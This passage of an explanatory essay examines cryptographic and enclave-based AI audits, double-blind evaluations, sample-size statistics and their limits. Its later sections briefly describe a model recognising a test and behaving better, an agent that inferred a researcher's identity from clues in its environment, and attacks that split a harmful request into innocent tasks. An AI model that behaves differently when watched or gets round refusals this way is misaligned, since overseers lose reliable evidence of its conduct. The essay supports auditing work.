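The auditor can't reliably reuse the test after this procedure, because the insurer sees the claims in the third step and could train its next model on them. An insurer receives new claims every day, so the auditor can easily draw another sample. Losing the test matters more when it consists of questions about biological weapons that experts spent months writing.

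### Three research systems

South and colleagues implemented the proving steps for ordinary neural networks and other common models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' ZKAudit protocol extended proofs to training and to questions about the training data. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues replaced the proofs with a trusted execution environment (TEE).

| System | Models tested | What it certifies | Cost |
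|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Eight small models, from a linear regression to a tiny language model | The committed weights produced each output on the test set | 0.1 seconds to 46 minutes of proving per output |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2 image classifiers and a small film recommender | The weights came from training on the committed data, and an agreed check gave the stated result | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
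| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | The protected machine ran a particular test on a particular model and got the stated score | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |

South and colleagues tested nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. Each proof covered a single token, took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB key. At that speed, a multiple-choice test with 10,000 questions would take about 322 days on one machine.

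South and colleagues also discuss how much of the result to publish. If the provider releases a proof for every test item, anyone can recalculate the score and look for patterns in the results. For example, a face-recognition system with a good overall score may do much better on white men than on other people. But the individual outputs can also help a competitor train a copy. The provider can avoid this by proving only the total, but then outsiders can't see which people the model does badly on. An auditor who cares about particular groups should therefore ask, before the test begins, for a proved score for each group.

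ZKAudit can prove the result of any computation on the weights and training data that both sides agree on. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced four examples:

- A censorship audit checks whether a recommender ranks an item lower than the model's own scores imply. It cost $0.42 to estimate the item's position to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 to within 1 point.
- A copyright audit compares a rightsholder's image with every item in the training set. It cost $108, or about 10 cents per training image.
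- A demographic audit, which computes statistics about the people or things in the training data, cost the same.
- A counterfactual audit trains the recommender twice, with one thing changed, and compares the results. It cost $8,456.

The paper points out that even $8,456 is only 0.07 per cent of the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison is too favourable, because the $8,456 covers only computation, while most of an accountant's fee pays for deciding what to examine and what the findings mean.

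The copyright audit also depends on how the parties measure similarity. Training may start from someone else's public model, in which case the proof doesn't cover the works used to train that model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against a provider or outsider who manipulates the training data.

In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the auditor and the provider each send encrypted files to a protected machine at Amazon. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A public log stores the statement. Customers can later use the model in another protected machine, which signs each reply together with the audit score.

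The researchers sent the model 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Amazon's protected machines had no graphics processor, so the model wrote fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares an unprotected processor with a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with newer protected graphics processors.

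The design lets a provider have a compressed version of its model audited and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the full one. This calls for caution, because the statement doesn't establish that the two behave alike. In the tests, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9 per cent, although the two also ran with different context sizes.

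If the audit ran on machines from several makers, nobody would have to rely on Amazon's hardware alone for the score, but a single compromised machine could leak the weights and the questions.

### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first evaluation in which an outside body tested a company's proprietary model while both sides kept their real confidential material secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of confidential material. The exercise took 28 minutes. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and the staff spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

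In the 2026 pilot, AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held back from all models. The prompts covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model on harmful content in the local context.

OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or responses. Because the questions stay secret, an evaluator can reuse them on the next model, which is a clear advantage over the procedure with proofs.

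Keeping the programs secret is harder. Normally both parties would read all the code to check that none of it copies their files to the outside, but the code that runs a commercial model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the protected machine guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out.

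The pilot didn't manage this. Rewriting Google's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the machine was running. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash.

These gaps matter because Google, the cloud company in the pilot, also owned the model. Trask and colleagues explain that a protected machine is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, so AVERI was relying partly on Google to keep the prompts from Google. An evaluator who distrusted Google would not have got the "cryptographic guarantees" promised in the abstract, as a cryptographer understands that phrase. But the arrangement is a real improvement on a contract for an evaluator who trusts Google's good faith and mainly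 fears that prompts will slip into training data by accident.

The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works, not that the model is safe. The pilot also ends when the machine shuts down, so a Gemini customer can't use it to confirm that Google still serves the tested weights. The fifth step of the insurer's audit would allow that check.

Model size is another limit. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* noted that researchers had run such evaluations only on a small language model, and called for significant gains in efficiency before they were tried on the most capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the most powerful models have weights that fill several terabytes, and protected hardware typically can't yet run them in practice. Trask and colleagues plan to spread the work over many processors,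 but consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

### From a test set to the population

A proved score covers only the test set. Luck and colleagues describe a dishonest provider who could therefore prove over 99 per cent accuracy with a model that got less than 30 per cent right on fresh samples. They also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating, often because the scheme allowed public test data or didn't specify when the provider would see the data.

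Their remedy starts with the definition of what the audit should establish. With A for the published architecture and W for the committed weights, as before, most schemes prove that

the share of examples (x, y) in the test set S with A(W, x) ≠ y is at most t.

Here y is the correct answer and t is the highest error rate the auditor will accept. Luck and colleagues replace the test set with the population D from which future cases will come:

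Pr[A(W, x) ≠ y] ≤ t, for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

No proof can check this directly, because nobody has data on the whole population. The auditor instead needs a random sample that is independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues ensure this independence by having the provider make its commitment before the auditor draws the sample. The provider then produces the proof.

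The order works because the provider commits to one model before the auditor draws the sample. Most random samples of a reasonable size resemble the population, so a bad model will probably do badly on whichever sample the auditor draws. A provider that sees the sample first can search for a model that happens to do well on it, and then the usual statistics no longer apply.

The audit can still give the wrong result, because even an honestly drawn sample can differ from the population. Luck and colleagues therefore include a margin δ. The auditor passes a model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, and concludes only that its error rate in the population is at most t + 2δ. With n examples, the probability of wrongly passing a model worse than t + 2δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), as is the probability of wrongly failing a model that meets the standard t. With 10,000 examples and a margin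 of 2 percentage points, each probability is below 1 in 1,000. A margin of 1 point requires 40,000 examples for the same bound.

Luck and colleagues show how to apply the remedy to accuracy and one measure of fairness between groups. It doesn't carry over easily to differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can influence a model. A privacy proof concerns the training data, which the provider chooses, so the auditor can't simply draw a fresh set. Luck and colleagues also think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the provider has largely seen.

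The guarantee holds only while future cases come from the population that the auditor sampled. If the auditor samples claims from a dry summer and the winter brings floods, the score may be a poor guide to how the model performs on winter claims, even though everyone followed the protocol.

### How many examples

Suppose the insurer's model gets 97 per cent of the sample right, and the auditor wants to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that its accuracy in the population is at least 95 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often a sample can flatter a model. For n independent examples,

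Pr[observed accuracy − true accuracy ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The gap ε is 0.02, and the auditor wants the right-hand side to be at most 0.01. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) = 4.605 ÷ 0.0008 ≈ 5,756.5,

so the auditor needs 5,757 fresh examples. "99 per cent confidence" here means that a model with a true accuracy below 95 per cent would score 97 per cent or more at most once in 100 such audits.

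The number of examples needed depends heavily on the gap. The auditor would need 23,026 examples to support the same conclusion about a model that scored 96 per cent, but only 922 for one that scored 100 per cent. The auditor also needs a full sample for each group of customers it wants to draw a separate conclusion about.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used it to set a sample size of 600 for an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points, and their estimate was off by 1.1 points. If each answer is either right or wrong, an exact calculation would support the insurer's 95 per cent with roughly 650 examples, fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires. An auditor can use the smaller number but should choose the method before seeing the score.

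In a small sample, a difference due to chance can look like a real one. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, 2.4 per cent of the compressed model's replies were toxic, against 2.6 per cent of the uncompressed model's. With 500 prompts, that is a difference of one reply.

The calculation also assumes a single attempt. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that privately entered 27 variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If an insurer could submit 27 inadequate models, each tested on a new sample of 5,757 claims, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 24 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 9,900 examples for each attempt. The audit report should therefore give the number of attempts, including failures.

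For a model within FlashProve's limits, proving the answers now costs less than having experts assess the claims. If each claim and decision fits into 1,024 tokens, 5,757 proofs would take about 15 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $45 at $3 an hour. If an assessor needs ten minutes to decide the correct outcome of each claim, the sample would take 960 hours of expert work.

### What a score leaves out

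A score can be proved correct and still come from a test that misses dangerous behavior. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a model might refuse every direct request for help with a cyberattack but still help someone who splits the attack into twenty innocent-looking programming tasks. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because attackers choose their prompts deliberately.

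The test may also cover too little of the product. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which adds parts such as a user interface, data sources and safety filters. One model can support many systems with different risks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says an international network of such institutes agrees that evaluators should test whole systems but has not settled how.

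A model may also recognise a test and behave better while it lasts, as Volkswagen's cars did. In a UK AISI experiment, researchers told an AI agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. It used network settings and security certificates to identify the institute by name, work out the full name of the person running the agent and reconstruct a timeline of their research. The experiment shows how many clues a test environment can contain, but not that models look for them on their own, since the agent was following instructions.

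Proofs of inference partly solve this problem. An auditor could send test questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with normal requests, and ask for proofs only afterwards. There would be fewer signs of a test in the model's input, and the auditor would still know which weights produced the replies. But the provider would see the questions, so this method would suit tests that the auditor doesn't need to reuse.

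Some evaluators want to look inside the model, and Trask and colleagues say that many of them require direct access to its weights for certain high-stakes tests. They may measure the model's internal activity while it answers, or alter that activity to see how the answer changes. In principle, a proof or a protected machine could provide any such measurement without revealing the weights. But both sides have to agree on the computation beforehand, and investigators often choose the next measurement after seeing the last result. Each new measurement would need another circuit or another round of approval.

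Much of what can go wrong lies outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers companies' safety and security practices, which include decisions by managers and staff. To find out whether the insurer investigates complaints, or whether an employee can overrule the model, an auditor has to read documents and interview people. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models.

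More access won't automatically fix this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of how to get useful results now that major AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand and trust their findings. For a confidential evaluation, that would include where the test data came from, how the evaluators judged the answers and what they asked to see but could not.

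### A narrow check when access is refused

The best reply to these objections is that auditors often can't get anything better. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations got access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the decision caused concern within the British government.

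A company in that position could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model before release, then prove the model's score on questions the institute sent afterwards. If the questions were too sensitive to share, the two sides could use a protected machine. The institute would learn much less than it would from weeks of testing, but it would have a score that the company could not have made up, unlike one in the company's own announcement, and it could later recognise the version tested.

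The argument works only if companies refuse outside testing because they fear exposing secrets. An ordinary API already lets outsiders test a model without seeing its weights. A company that refuses even that probably has other reasons, such as time, cost or politics, and cryptography can't compel it to take part.

A narrow check can also do harm if a company offers it in place of an inspection it would otherwise have had to accept, and then calls the model "audited". An institute can reduce that risk by accepting the check and publishing, next to the score, a list of the tests the company refused.
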